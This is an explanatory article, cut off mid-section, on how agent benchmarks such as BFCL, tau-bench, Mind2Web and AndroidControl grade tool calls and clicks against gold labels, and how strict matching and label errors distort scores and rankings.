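# Reference-matching grading and label errors in agent action benchmarks

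## How does a benchmark decide whether an agent acted correctly?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools or a screen to carry out a user's request in one or more steps. It may look up an order and refund it, fill in a web form, or edit a program's files. A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of such tasks with a procedure for grading each attempt, usually as pass or fail. Leaderboards report the share of attempts that pass.

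Grading an agent's actions is harder than grading a multiple-choice exam because there is usually more than one way to complete a task. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced what became the standard test of whether models can call functions. They wrote that no such standard had existed before for two reasons, one of which was that it is difficult to tell when a call is valid.

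Many benchmarks fix the right answer, called the gold label, in advance. It may be an action, a sequence of actions, a final answer, or the correct final state of a database. The grader is the program, model or person that judges the agent's behaviour. It can examine the trajectory, which is the full record of one attempt with its actions, tool outputs and messages, and the final state of the environment. These can conflict. In an example from Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends its conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database.

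### One call and five graders

NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation*, a documentation page, contains an example small enough to grade by hand. The tool is `get_weather`. It has a required parameter, `city`, and an optional one, `units`, which defaults to Celsius. A user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco (NVIDIA's version adds New York). The gold label is a tool call, that is, an action written as a function name with arguments:

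`get_weather(city="San Francisco")`

Suppose the agent writes this instead:

`get_weather(city="San Francisco", units="celsius")`

A tool call that omits the unit does the same thing as one that specifies Celsius, because the tool defaults to Celsius. Whether the agent passes depends on the grader.

Exact match compares the two strings and fails the agent because they differ. It would also fail a call that differed only by a stray space.

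AST matching first parses each call into an abstract syntax tree of function name, parameters and values. The tree leaves out punctuation and whitespace, as *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) explains, so formatting differences don't affect the match, but the added unit still might. The strictest measure in *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) requires the whole parsed object to be identical to the gold one, so the agent fails again. A matcher that accepts the default value for an optional parameter passes the agent.

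Execution-based grading runs the agent's call and grades the result. Here, the agent's call and the reference call return the same temperature, so the agent passes, provided the weather service does not update between the two runs.

State-based grading inspects the database, file system or application after the agent finishes. It can show whether the agent did the task only when the task is to change something, such as making a booking or issuing a refund. A weather lookup changes nothing, so an agent that never called the tool would pass as well as one that did.

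A language-model judge reads the request and grades the trajectory against written criteria. It would most likely pass the call because Celsius is the default, though it might decide otherwise on another run. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), BFCL's deterministic matcher avoids the cost and variance of such judges. A judge may also still rely on the gold label. The judge prompt for BFCL tasks in *UniACE* (2026) supplies the gold calls and instructs the model to check the function name, arguments and number of calls against them, then return 0 or 1. This is still reference matching, meaning grading by comparison with the gold action, but a language model makes the comparison.

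In practice, benchmarks mix these methods. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four tool-calling benchmarks, describes BFCL as using AST matching for calls and comparing simulator states. τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, checks both the database and what the agent tells the customer. If a task requires every check to pass, one mistaken check can fail a correct agent.

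### Where wrong verdicts come from

When a grader fails the call with the added unit, the comparison rule is at fault. The gold call and the agent's call are both right, but the rule doesn't treat them as equivalent. Numbers cause the same problem. Anthropic found that the grader for CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers, penalised the answer "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". A sensible tolerance would have prevented this.

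Making the matching more tolerant does not fix a wrong gold label. Suppose the user had asked for Fahrenheit but the annotator recorded the call without a unit. The grader would then fail an agent that requests Fahrenheit and pass one that ignores the user's request. Running the calls and comparing their results would not help either, because the reference temperature would come from the wrong call.

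Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a real label error of this sort in τ²-bench. A user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. The gold answer is $1,628, which includes the reservations the user asked to cancel. The agent made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the correct state, but it failed the task because its total didn't match the gold answer. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a task is correct only if its gold end state is faithful to the starting state and the user's instructions, and reachable from them.

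A third possibility is that nobody has made a plain mistake about the answer, but the task is underspecified: its instructions allow several correct outcomes, and the gold label accepts only some of them. The original request named no unit. Because San Francisco is in the United States, an agent might reasonably ask the tool for Fahrenheit, while the gold call yields Celsius, which is also reasonable. Anthropic describes a similar case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which a task can require a script without naming a file path while the tests look for the script at one particular path. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is good if two experts in the domain, working independently, would reach the same verdict on it.

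The three problems have different remedies. One requires a different comparison rule, another a corrected label, and the last a rewritten task or a longer list of accepted outcomes. Published audits do not always categorize these problems the same way. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts recorded failures into genuine agent failures, evaluator false negatives, broken tasks and unclear cases. Its "broken task" category covers impossible instructions, environments that block the agent, and outdated reference states. The paper therefore classifies an outdated gold label as a broken task and a checker's rejection of a good answer as an evaluator false negative, even though the agent did its job in both cases.

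### From single verdicts to a score

A grader produces a false negative when it fails correct behaviour and a false positive when it passes incorrect behaviour. Both definitions presuppose a true verdict, which in practice is the judgment of a person who has read the whole trajectory. But people sometimes disagree. Li (2026) reports in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that two experts agreed on 89.3 percent of 84 web-agent trajectories that both had labelled. The "true" success rate in what follows is therefore a useful idealisation.

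Let p be that true success rate. Let b be the false-negative rate, the share of correct attempts that the grader fails, and a the false-positive rate, the share of incorrect attempts that it passes. The grader passes a fraction 1 − b of the correct attempts and a fraction a of the rest, so on average

observed score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

If an agent succeeds on 80 percent of tasks, and the grader fails 15 percent of its successes (b = 0.15) and passes 3 percent of its failures (a = 0.03), the formula gives a measured success rate of 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.686. Out of 1,000 tasks, the grader passes 680 of the 800 the agent solves and 6 of the 200 it doesn't. The leaderboard therefore shows 68.6 percent, which is 11.4 points below the agent's true success rate.

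With the same numbers, the false-negative rate, the share of correct attempts marked as failures, is 15 percent, while the share of recorded failures that are wrong is 120 of 314, or 38 percent. An audit may measure either. Dong and colleagues sampled only trajectories already marked FAIL, so their figures are shares of failures and can't be used as b in the formula. The difference between the two rates depends on the agent. Suppose one recorded failure in ten is wrong and there are no false positives. An agent with an observed score of 80 percent then has 2 wrong verdicts and 82 correct attempts per hundred tasks, so b is about 2 percent. An agent with an observed score of 10 percent has 9 wrong verdicts and 19 correct attempts, so b is about 47 percent.

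The formula is old. Rogan and Gladen used the relationship in 1978 to correct estimates of how common a condition is when the test for it makes errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language-model judges, but nothing in the algebra depends on what sort of grader made the errors. Rearranged, it is a straight line:

observed score = a + (1 − a − b)p.

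With the error rates above, an agent that always succeeds would score 0.85 and one that always fails would score 0.03, with all others in between. The measured score equals the true success rate at p = a/(a + b). The grader overrates agents below that point and underrates agents above it. With a = 0.03 and b = 0.15, this strict grader underrates every agent that succeeds on more than about 17 percent of tasks. Lee and colleagues work through the example of a lenient judge with a = 0.30 and b = 0.10, which would overrate most agents because the two rates are equal at 75 percent. A matcher that accepts only one gold action should resemble the strict grader more than the lenient one, at least while its labels are right.

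### What happens to the gap between two agents

People often use benchmarks to rank agents, and it is tempting to hope that grading errors cancel out in a comparison. If both agents face the same a and b, the errors partly do. The constant a drops out when one score is subtracted from the other, and what remains is

observed gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap.

The factor 1 − a − b is called Youden's index, or J. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking it before trusting any corrected score. In the running example, J is 0.82. Agents with true rates of 0.85 and 0.80 receive scores of 0.727 and 0.686, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4.1. The better agent still scores higher on average as long as a + b is below 1.

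The smaller gap is still harder to detect, because the sampling noise does not shrink with it. If the two agents' results and the grading errors are independent, it takes roughly twice as many tasks to establish the difference with the same confidence. Much worse values of J occur in practice. Li had three language-model judges assess code patches from 20 pairs of agent versions without running them, and found a median J between 0.19 and 0.38, depending on the judge. At such values, a true gap of 5 points would appear as one or two, even if the judge had the same error rates on both versions.

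Unequal error rates are more dangerous. Set a to zero for simplicity, and let agent A truly succeed on 85 percent of tasks and agent B on 80 percent. If the grader wrongly fails 20 percent of A's correct attempts and only 5 percent of B's, the scores are

A: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

B: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

The worse agent now leads by eight points. A smaller difference in error rates would also put it ahead. With B's false-negative rate held at 5 percent, A loses its lead once its own rate passes about 10.6 percent. Li shows that the order can flip only when the effect of the difference in error rates outweighs the true gap multiplied by J, so a smaller difference is enough when the agents' true scores are closer. Here J for agent B is 0.95, so the true gap contributes 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 points in A's favour. The extra false negatives lower A's score by 0.15 × 85 = 12.75 points, which leaves A eight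 points behind.

A harmless habit can cause a grader to wrongly fail one agent more often than another. If agent A always spells out default values and agent B never does, an exact-match grader would fail A and pass B on the weather task and on every similar task. Adding more of these tasks would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Something similar happened when Li compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Measured by the final state of the database, Claude succeeded on 71.1 percent of attempts and GPT-4o on 62.0 percent. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as judge, GPT-4o led by 17.8 points. The reversal seems to be partly due to a rule in the τ-bench policies that an agent should not call a tool and reply to the user in the same turn. Claude's successful retail conversations contained an average of 7.4 turns that broke this rule,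 while GPT-4o's contained 0.5. Across the retail and airline tasks, the judge rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in 31.7 percent of those rejections. It rejected 236 of GPT-4o's successful conversations and never cited the rule.

Whether those rejections were errors depends on how success is defined. The rule is in the policy, and the judge was instructed to check that the agent had followed it, but the database check doesn't test for this. Li uses the database as the reference standard but expressly declines to call it ground truth. That seems right, because the ranking of the two agents depended on how success was defined.

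## Why does matching against one gold tool call reject correct calls?

Li's judge applied a policy rule that the database check ignored, and that rule partly determined which agent did better. A matcher is less likely to produce this kind of surprise because its definition of success is a few hundred lines of code, and anyone who reads them can work out which correct calls it will reject.

BFCL's package page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists AST matching as the method of version 1. AST matching applies to single-turn tasks, in which the agent receives one request and some tool descriptions and must answer with the right call or calls. For the multi-turn tasks of later versions, BFCL also compares simulator states. Meta has copied the checker into Llama Stack, its open-source framework for AI applications. Unless another source is named, the rules described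 below come from that code change, Llama Stack's *feat*. It ports version 3, so Berkeley's current code may differ in places.

### How the BFCL checker grades a call

The gold label for a single-turn task is not quite a single call. For each parameter, it lists the values that the annotators accept. For the San Francisco weather request, a label in this format might be

`{"get_weather": {"city": ["San Francisco", "SF"], "units": ["celsius", ""]}}`

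The empty string means the agent may leave the parameter out. This label therefore covers four calls: two names for the city, each with or without the unit.

The checker first removes line breaks from the agent's output, adds square brackets if they are missing, and (for Python tasks) runs the result through Python's own parser. Output that doesn't parse fails. The checker then keeps only named arguments, so `get_weather("San Francisco")`, a valid Python call, loses its city and fails for lacking a required parameter. The checker does evaluate arithmetic, so an agent that writes `3/5` gets credit for 0.6.

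The checker then compares the number of calls and the function name. If the label contains one call, the agent must make exactly one, and the name must match character for character. This can reject a correct call because OpenAI's function-calling interface doesn't allow dots in function names, so an agent that uses it has to write an underscore instead. The checker used to allow for this with a manually maintained list of models, but Meta's developers deleted the list while revising their port, in Llama Stack's *factor in diff review comments*. Without a rule like this, an agent on that interface fails whenever the function name in the label contains a dot.

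The agent must supply every parameter that the tool requires, and any parameter it supplies must appear in both the tool's description and the gold label. The gold-label condition can reject correct calls. If the annotator had listed only `city` for the weather call, then `units="celsius"` would count as an "unexpected parameter", even though the tool's description includes it.

Types must match too. The main exception is that a whole number passes where the tool takes a decimal. Both `n=20.0` and `n="20"` fail for an integer parameter. The JSON spelling `true` fails where the label has Python's `True`, because the parser reads `true` as a variable name.

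For string values, the checker deletes spaces and the characters `, . / - _ * ^` and converts everything to lower case. It does the same to the accepted values, then looks for a match. A comment in the code explains that a model shouldn't lose marks for writing "April 1,2024" instead of "April 1, 2024". A number must equal an accepted value exactly. Lists must have the same elements in the same order, a rule that *Reasoning through Exploration* also describes. If the agent omits an optional parameter, the call fails unless the label includes the empty string as an accepted value.

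Some requests, such as one for the weather in two cities, need several calls in parallel. The agent must make exactly as many calls as the label contains, in any order. The checker goes through the gold calls one at a time, pairs each with the first unused agent call that satisfies it, and never revises a pairing. If both of the agent's calls satisfy the first gold call but only one satisfies the second, the checker may pair that one with the first and reject a correct answer.

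One unmatched call fails the whole answer, so even a small error rate per call accumulates in answers with several calls. If the checker rejects 3 percent of correct calls, independently of each other, it will reject about 11 percent of correct answers with four calls.

### Which equivalent calls pass

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, the documentation for another port of the benchmark, includes a complete BFCL item. A user has a die that lands on six 60 percent of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The gold call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. BFCL graded this item's category by running the call, but the matching rules are easy to apply to it. The other calls in the table are invented.

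| Difference | Gold call | Equivalent call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument order, number format | `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` | `calc_binomial_probability(p=0.60, k=5, n=20)` | Pass |
| Order of parallel calls | `get_weather(city="Paris")`, `get_weather(city="Rome")` | the same two calls, Rome first | Pass |
| Default value | `get_weather(city="Paris")` | `get_weather(city="Paris", units="celsius")` | Pass only if the label lists the default |
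| Synonym | `get_weather(city="New York")` | `get_weather(city="NYC")` | Pass only if the label lists "NYC" |
| Free text | `send_message(text="I'm running 10 minutes late")` | `send_message(text="I'll be there 10 minutes late")` | Pass only if the label lists the wording |
| Order within a list | `add_toppings(items=["onion", "olives"])` | `add_toppings(items=["olives", "onion"])` | Pass only if the label lists both orders |
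| One call or several | `get_forecasts(cities=["Paris", "Rome"])` | `get_weather(city="Paris")`, `get_weather(city="Rome")` | Fail |
| Different tool, same effect | `cancel_order(id=7)` | `update_order(id=7, status="cancelled")` | Fail |
| Harmless extra lookup | `cancel_order(id=7)` | `get_order(id=7)`, `cancel_order(id=7)` | Fail |

Parsing handles the first row, and the pairing rule handles the second. The next four depend on the annotator anticipating the correct alternatives. An annotator can reasonably be expected to do this for a unit of temperature, which has only a few values, but can't anticipate every acceptable wording of a message.

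The string clean-up was meant to spare annotators some of this work, but it ignores what a string means. It prevents some false negatives, but it still treats "April 1, 2024" and "2024-04-01" as different values. It also creates false positives. It treats "1/12/2024" and "11/2/2024" as the same value because both become 1122024, and it makes the file names `log_1.txt` and `log1.txt` identical.

Accepting more argument values would not make the calls in the last three rows pass, because the label fixes the function name and the number of calls. A careful agent may score even lower than the table suggests. Suppose it first calls only `get_order`, to check the order before cancelling it. A single-turn test has no next step, so the checker rejects that call because its name doesn't match the label.

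Benchmarks with multi-step tasks can match less strictly. *MCPToolBench++* (2025), which tests tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to tools), compares the agent's plan with the gold plan as a graph of dependencies. In one task, a charting call needs the results of four other calls that can run in parallel, so the graph puts the charting call last and leaves the other four unordered. But according to the paper, models often get the same job done through different sequences of tools, and a single gold plan describes only one sequence.

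It is harder to say how often such rejections happen in practice. Vaghasiya and colleagues found wrong verdicts on 20 percent of 200 BFCL v4 tasks, but the failures they describe in detail come from the multi-turn state checks, so the figure is not an estimate for single-turn matching.

### When the right answer is no call

BFCL also includes "irrelevance" tasks, in which none of the available tools is supposed to fit the request and any call is an error. The scoring function for these tasks doesn't use a gold call. It passes any answer in which it can't find a function call. This includes refusals and clarifying questions, but also an attempted call that doesn't parse because its closing bracket is missing. The "relevance" tasks reverse the test, so any call that parses passes, whatever its arguments.

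A model that never called a tool would score 100 percent on irrelevance, so the score means little by itself. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets and tested them on BFCL. The copy trained on APIGen had the best irrelevance score, 97.5 percent, and the worst score on simple Python calls, 61.5 percent. The copy trained on their own data scored 92.9 percent on irrelevance and 82.0 percent on simple Python calls. Without this training, the model scored 1.3 percent on irrelevance, meaning it called a tool almost every time.

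It is debatable whether every call on such a task should fail. Suppose a user asks about the traffic laws of Texas, and the only tool searches lawsuits by topic and state. An annotator could fairly label this "no call", since lawsuits are not statutes and the model may already know the answer. But court decisions often quote the statute they apply, and a search does no damage. An agent that found a ruling and quoted the relevant section would help the user but still fail. Much depends on the tool's description, since a search is pointless if the tool finds cases only by the names of the parties but sensible if it covers "legal documents". Two experts could easily disagree, which is a fault in the task by Anthropic's rule of thumb. The category also doesn't distinguish an agent that searches for lawsuits from one that files a lawsuit.

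*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes two kinds of negatives, which are requests where the agent should avoid calling a particular tool or any tool at all. Negatives make up 500 of the benchmark's 3,000 requests, which are in Chinese. Any call is an error on a "global" negative, while a "targeted" negative rules out only calls to one designated tool. If the Texas request were a targeted negative, the lawsuit search would still be marked wrong, but the agent could look for the answer with another tool.

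The choice of negatives also affects how models rank. On PluginEval's standard mix, GPT-5.4 made a forbidden call on 33.2 percent of negatives, the highest rate of the five models Xu and colleagues tested. On a mix with more easy items, its rate was 4.2 percent, the lowest of the five. PluginEval calls a negative "hard" if a reference model gets it wrong on every run. A mislabeled item would also fit that definition, so selecting hard negatives could also select label errors. There is little sign of this in the audit by Xu and colleagues, in which each of three reviewers disagreed with at most three of 300 labels on whether the tool was needed. But only 50 of the 300 items were negatives, so three errors among them would be 6 percent.

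Choosing the available tools more carefully would also help. For each example, Greenstein and colleagues retrieve the 20 tools most similar to the request and have a language model rate from 1 to 5 how plausibly each could answer it. For requests that need one call, they discard every tool that scores 3 or more, except the intended one. The remaining decoys look relevant to the request but can't fulfill it. They use this filter to make training data, and it would work equally well for a test, though it relies on a model's judgment of plausibility instead of an annotator's.

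### What a looser match can fix

The easiest fix is to normalise both calls before comparing them. A program can convert all dates to one format and fill in every default that the tool's description states, which would solve the `units="celsius"` problem even if the annotator hadn't anticipated it. The BFCL checker never looks up defaults and relies on the label instead. Normalisation rules do have to depend on what each parameter means, because deleting hyphens is harmless in a city name but wrong in a file name.

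Annotators can also add to the lists of accepted values, for instance after reading the answers that failed. This works well for synonyms but badly when values depend on each other, because the checker tests each parameter separately. In the dice problem, five sixes in 20 rolls is the same event as 15 rolls that are not sixes, so `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)` is also correct. To accept it, the annotator would have to list 5 and 15 for `k`, and 0.6 and 0.4 for `p`. The checker would then also accept `k=5` with `p=0.4`, which gives a probability of 7.5 percent instead of the correct 0.13 percent. A label that listed whole calls would avoid the problem but would be much longer.

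*CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* does not grade the wording of free text. It uses placeholder tokens for parameters whose text may have no single right answer, and for values that depend on earlier steps. It also reports a separate structural score, which requires only the right calls and parameter names. Neither measure shows whether the agent sent the right message.

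PluginEval requires tool names to match exactly, but uses a language model to compare arguments. For each matched tool, GPT-5.2 decides whether the agent's arguments mean the same as the gold arguments, and it may accept aliases, different formats and equivalent numbers. It has to be strict about time, so a range of dates doesn't match a single gold date. Under these rules, "NYC" should match "New York", but calling `update_order` instead of `cancel_order` still fails. If a request needs a tool, an extra lookup shouldn't count against the agent, because the request fails only for a missing tool, a wrong argument or a judge error.

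Xu and colleagues let the judge use the user's request only to interpret the gold call, not to add requirements or override the label. If the gold call has the wrong date, an agent that gives the right date fails, even if the user stated it clearly. Their reviewers checked the labels of 250 requests that need a tool and found faulty arguments in five to nine of them, depending on the reviewer. A better judge would still have to grade those requests against the faulty labels.

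In a second audit, the reviewers assumed the gold calls were correct and checked 300 of the judge's verdicts. They confirmed every verdict of a missed or spurious call, but only 88 to 93 of 100 verdicts of a parameter error. The judge was brought in to compare the meaning of arguments, yet about one in ten of its rejections for parameter errors is doubtful even if the gold calls are correct.

Like a strict matcher, a judge that decides from the request alone, without a gold call, is prone to rejecting correct default values. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested seven judge models in roughly this way, one argument at a time. They set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 percent of all correct arguments. On 630 single-turn requests, the judges accepted correct values that matched a tool's default 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct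 values that appeared in the dialogue. The judges had read the default in the tool description, and default values were correct about as often as the others. Such a judge would be more likely to reject the default `units="celsius"` than a unit that the user had named.

Adding a written explanation of why the default applied raised acceptance to between 73 and 88 percent on the 142 defaults for which Ma and colleagues had one. But supporting text also led judges to accept wrong values. For each of 59 wrong values, the researchers gave four judges extracts from the agent's history that happened to contain the value. Three of the judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of them, while the largest model accepted two. A stronger judge may therefore be harder to mislead, but PluginEval instructs its judge to follow the gold call in any case.

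### The case for strict matching

Strict matching is still used despite these objections partly because it takes little work. Patil and colleagues point out that AST matching scales easily to thousands of functions. It needs only a description and a label, so nobody has to build working versions of the functions. Grading calls by running them takes more work. Llama Stack's code for doing this, in the same file as its matching rules, needs access keys to outside services for some functions. It also waits two seconds before each request to a geocoding website, and where the right answer changes over time, it accepts numbers up to 20 percent away from the expected one.

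A matcher also gives the same call the same verdict every time, which matters most in experiments that compare two versions of the same request. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, studied how speech recognition mistakes affect tool calls by changing one word at a time in 210 requests and grading the resulting calls under a frozen rule. Changing a number lowered accuracy by 21.9 points, and changing a function word such as "the" lowered it by 2.9. With a judge whose verdicts varied from run to run, some of that difference could have been noise. Their example of a harmful edit changes a requested temperature from 22 to 32, and the experiment needs an exact comparison of values in that case.

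Some of the calls that a strict matcher rejects are wrong. A weather service may not recognise "NYC" as "New York", and a real tool that takes an integer may well reject the string `"20"`. The case for using a matcher is stronger when more of a benchmark's parameters are identifiers, numbers and fixed options, because there are fewer correct alternatives for it to reject.

When the BFCL checker rejects a call, it attaches a code for the rule the call broke, such as `unexpected_param` for the unlisted unit or `missing_optional` for an omitted default. Anyone who suspects that the checker is rejecting correct calls can filter the failures by these codes and read them.

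## Why do recorded clicks and taps underrate web and phone agents?

A tool call names the operation it performs, but a web or phone agent acts by clicking or tapping one of perhaps hundreds of elements on a screen. The same task can often start from a menu, a search box or a link in the middle of the page. Several widely used benchmarks still grade these agents by reference matching. A person carries out each task once while software records every screen and action, and the agent then has to reproduce the recording step by step.

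### How a recording becomes a test

To build *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to propose and demonstrate tasks on 137 real websites. The benchmark has 2,350 tasks, averaging 7.3 actions each. At every step the agent receives the task, a snapshot of the page and the crowdworker's earlier actions. If the agent clicks the wrong link at step 2, it fails that step but still sees the page the crowdworker saw at step 3. Researchers call this offline grading because the agent's actions never change the page.

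An action in Mind2Web is a target element plus an operation (click, type or select). The step success rate is the share of steps in which the agent picks an acceptable element and its operation matches, including any text it types. Deng and colleagues also score the operation alone, but *Ponder & Press* (2024) showed that always answering "click" gets over 80 percent on that measure. For agents that see only a screenshot and answer with coordinates, *SeeClick* (2024) accepts any click inside the gold element's bounding box, the rectangle it occupies on the page.

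The phone dataset *Android in the Wild* (AITW; Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains 715,142 demonstrations from people operating emulated Android devices with a mouse. It records each gesture as the points where the finger touches the screen and lifts. Two actions can match only if they are the same type. Two taps match if they are within 14 percent of the screen from each other or land in the same detected element, and two swipes match if both are mainly vertical or both mainly horizontal. These rules can accept a tap on a neighbouring button or a swipe in the wrong direction, but they never match typing a search with tapping a link, even if both lead to the same place.

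*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) introduced AndroidControl, which 20 annotators recorded over a year. Here too, the agent's action must match the recorded one in type and details. The recording gives the position of a click, so whoever runs the benchmark needs a rule for how close the agent's click must be. In the low-level version of the test, the agent reads an instruction for each step, such as clicking the profile element at the bottom right. In the high-level version, it reads only the goal, such as changing a profile name.

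In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the best agent they tested on AndroidControl matched 95 percent of recorded steps with low-level instructions and 79 percent with the goal alone. Much of that gap must come from the extra planning. But some of it may arise because an agent that isn't told which button to press can choose a different route from the annotator's.

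### One rejected step can fail a whole task

Wrong rejections accumulate over the steps of a task as they do over parallel calls. If the grader wrongly rejects 5 percent of a perfect agent's steps, independently of each other, it fails 40 percent of ten-step trajectories and 31 percent of trajectories of Mind2Web's average length. In practice, the rejections may cluster on websites with many routes, where an agent has more chances to leave the recorded one. Depending on how the rejections cluster, a 5 percent error rate per step could affect between 5 and 50 percent of ten-step tasks.

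Whole-task scores on Mind2Web were therefore low. The largest model that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned matched 52.0 percent of steps but only 5.2 percent of complete tasks, even on websites it had seen in training. *AgentBench* (2023) made step success its main Mind2Web measure because even the best language models completed fewer than one task in ten.

Step success avoids the compounding, but it can also overrate an agent. The recording returns the agent to the right page after every mistake, so the agent never has to notice or undo one. Step success therefore gives no credit for the ability to recover, and it counts a mistake the agent would never have recovered from as only one failed step.

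Agreement with a recording also depends on the habits of the people who made it. Chai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AMEX*, trained one version of a phone agent, SphAgent, on AITW and another on their own AMEX dataset. The AITW version matched 76.3 percent of the test steps in AITW and 45.6 percent in AMEX. The AMEX version matched 69.3 percent in AMEX and 56.2 percent in AITW. Part of the gap arises because the apps in AMEX are newer and look different. But Chai and colleagues noticed that AITW's annotators tended to search for an app, while theirs tended to browse the app library. Both methods open the app, but an agent that has learned one is marked wrong on steps recorded with the other.

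### What happened on live websites

In 2024, two groups tested the same agents on the same tasks both against the recordings and on live websites. Zheng, Gou and colleagues, in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, used 90 Mind2Web tasks. They updated dates that had passed and replaced tasks that the websites no longer supported. A person judged whether each live attempt had succeeded. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

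| Agent | Live website | Recording, every step matches | Recording, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, with a person locating the element | 51.1 | 13.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4V, choosing elements from a list | 37.8 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4 | 13.3 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 8.9 | 4.4 | 24.4 |

FLAN-T5-XL, a small model that the researchers had trained on Mind2Web's recordings, beat GPT-4 offline by every measure but lost to it on live websites. That reversal is weak evidence, since GPT-4 completed 12 live tasks and FLAN-T5-XL completed 8. The comparison with GPT-4V, which also receives an image of the page, is much harder to attribute to chance. When GPT-4V chose elements from a list, it completed 3 tasks offline and 34 live, while FLAN-T5-XL completed 4 offline and 8 live.

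Zheng and colleagues mostly blame the recordings, which show only one workable plan for a task that may have several. They are probably right, but their experiment doesn't isolate this cause. An agent on a live website can also back out of a wrong page and try again, which will have produced some of the extra successes.

*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found a similar reversal with automatic grading. For each task, it marked "key nodes", the states that every route has to pass through. To find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, an agent must reach the right page, filter by genre and sort the results, but it may arrive through a search engine or sort before filtering. On 40 tasks, the three models scored as follows.

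| Model | Recorded steps matched | Key nodes reached live |
|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 35.4% |

MindAct, the model trained on Mind2Web, went from first to last. The three models barely differ in whole-task success, since MindAct completed three live tasks and the others completed four each. Time is also a confounder. The websites had a year to change after Mind2Web's release, and 96 of the 780 tasks that Pan and colleagues examined had expired completely. MindAct may have learned pages that no longer existed in that form.

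Chai and colleagues instead asked people to judge the agent's recorded answers. SphAgent's actions matched the labels on 78.72 percent of steps across AITW's whole test set. Human annotators then reviewed a sample of episodes in which agreement was much lower, about 66 percent, and accepted 86.43 percent of the agent's actions. They accepted 93.95 percent in a random sample of the remaining episodes.

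The paper uses these three figures together as evidence that the labels are misleading, but they describe different sets of episodes. If both samples are representative, people would accept between 86 and 94 percent of the agent's actions across the whole test set, which is 8 to 15 points above the reported score. In the low-agreement sample, about 34 percent of the agent's actions didn't match the label, but people rejected only 13.6 percent of its actions, so at least 60 percent of the mismatches were acceptable. This estimate is approximate because the annotators first removed repeated screenshots. They accepted only 81.25 percent of the recorded human actions in that sample, a smaller share than they accepted of the agent's.

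### Accepting the same steps in another order

Someone shopping for black shoes in size 10 can set the colour filter before or after the size filter. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (Röder, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) allowed for such differences in order when regrading 90 Mind2Web tasks without a live website. If an element that an annotator had used at one step was also on the page at another step of the same task, and the order made no difference, the regrading accepted it at both steps. Scores rose by up to 8.3 percent. *ScribeAgent* (2024) had earlier reported an average rise of 8 percent in task success and element accuracy from its own adjustments to Mind2Web's grading.

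Most reasonable alternatives are not in the recording at all, so this method can't find them. Röder and colleagues also sorted the errors of one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, by hand:

| Reason for the mismatch | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Another reasonable action | 39.2% |
| Faulty reasoning by the agent | 21.5% |
| Confusion between similar elements | 20.3% |
| Filters in another order | 11.4% |
| Suspected fault in the dataset | 7.6% |

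The "reasonable actions" include opening Nike's brand page when the annotator used the "Shoes" category, and using the search bar instead of filters.

These percentages fit a total of 79 errors in a run of 168 steps. If that reading is right, the grader rejected 40 steps that were reasonable or merely out of order, and accepted 89. Assuming the accepted steps were all correct, its false-negative rate was about 31 percent per step, far above the 5 percent in the example. At that rate it would fail 93 percent of perfect seven-step trajectories. A reasonable step isn't necessarily correct, though. Nike's brand page might be a dead end, and nobody can click on it in an offline test to check.

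### AndroidControl-Curated

*AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025) went further and changed AndroidControl's labels and instructions as well as its comparison rule. The researchers had observed that even the best models seemed stuck at around 60 percent on the high-level version of the benchmark. On the corrected version, Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest model they tested, rose from 61.2 to 76.5 percent.

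Their first change concerned clicks. They describe the original rule as point matching, which accepts a predicted click p if it is close enough to the recorded click g:

‖p − g‖ ≤ τ.

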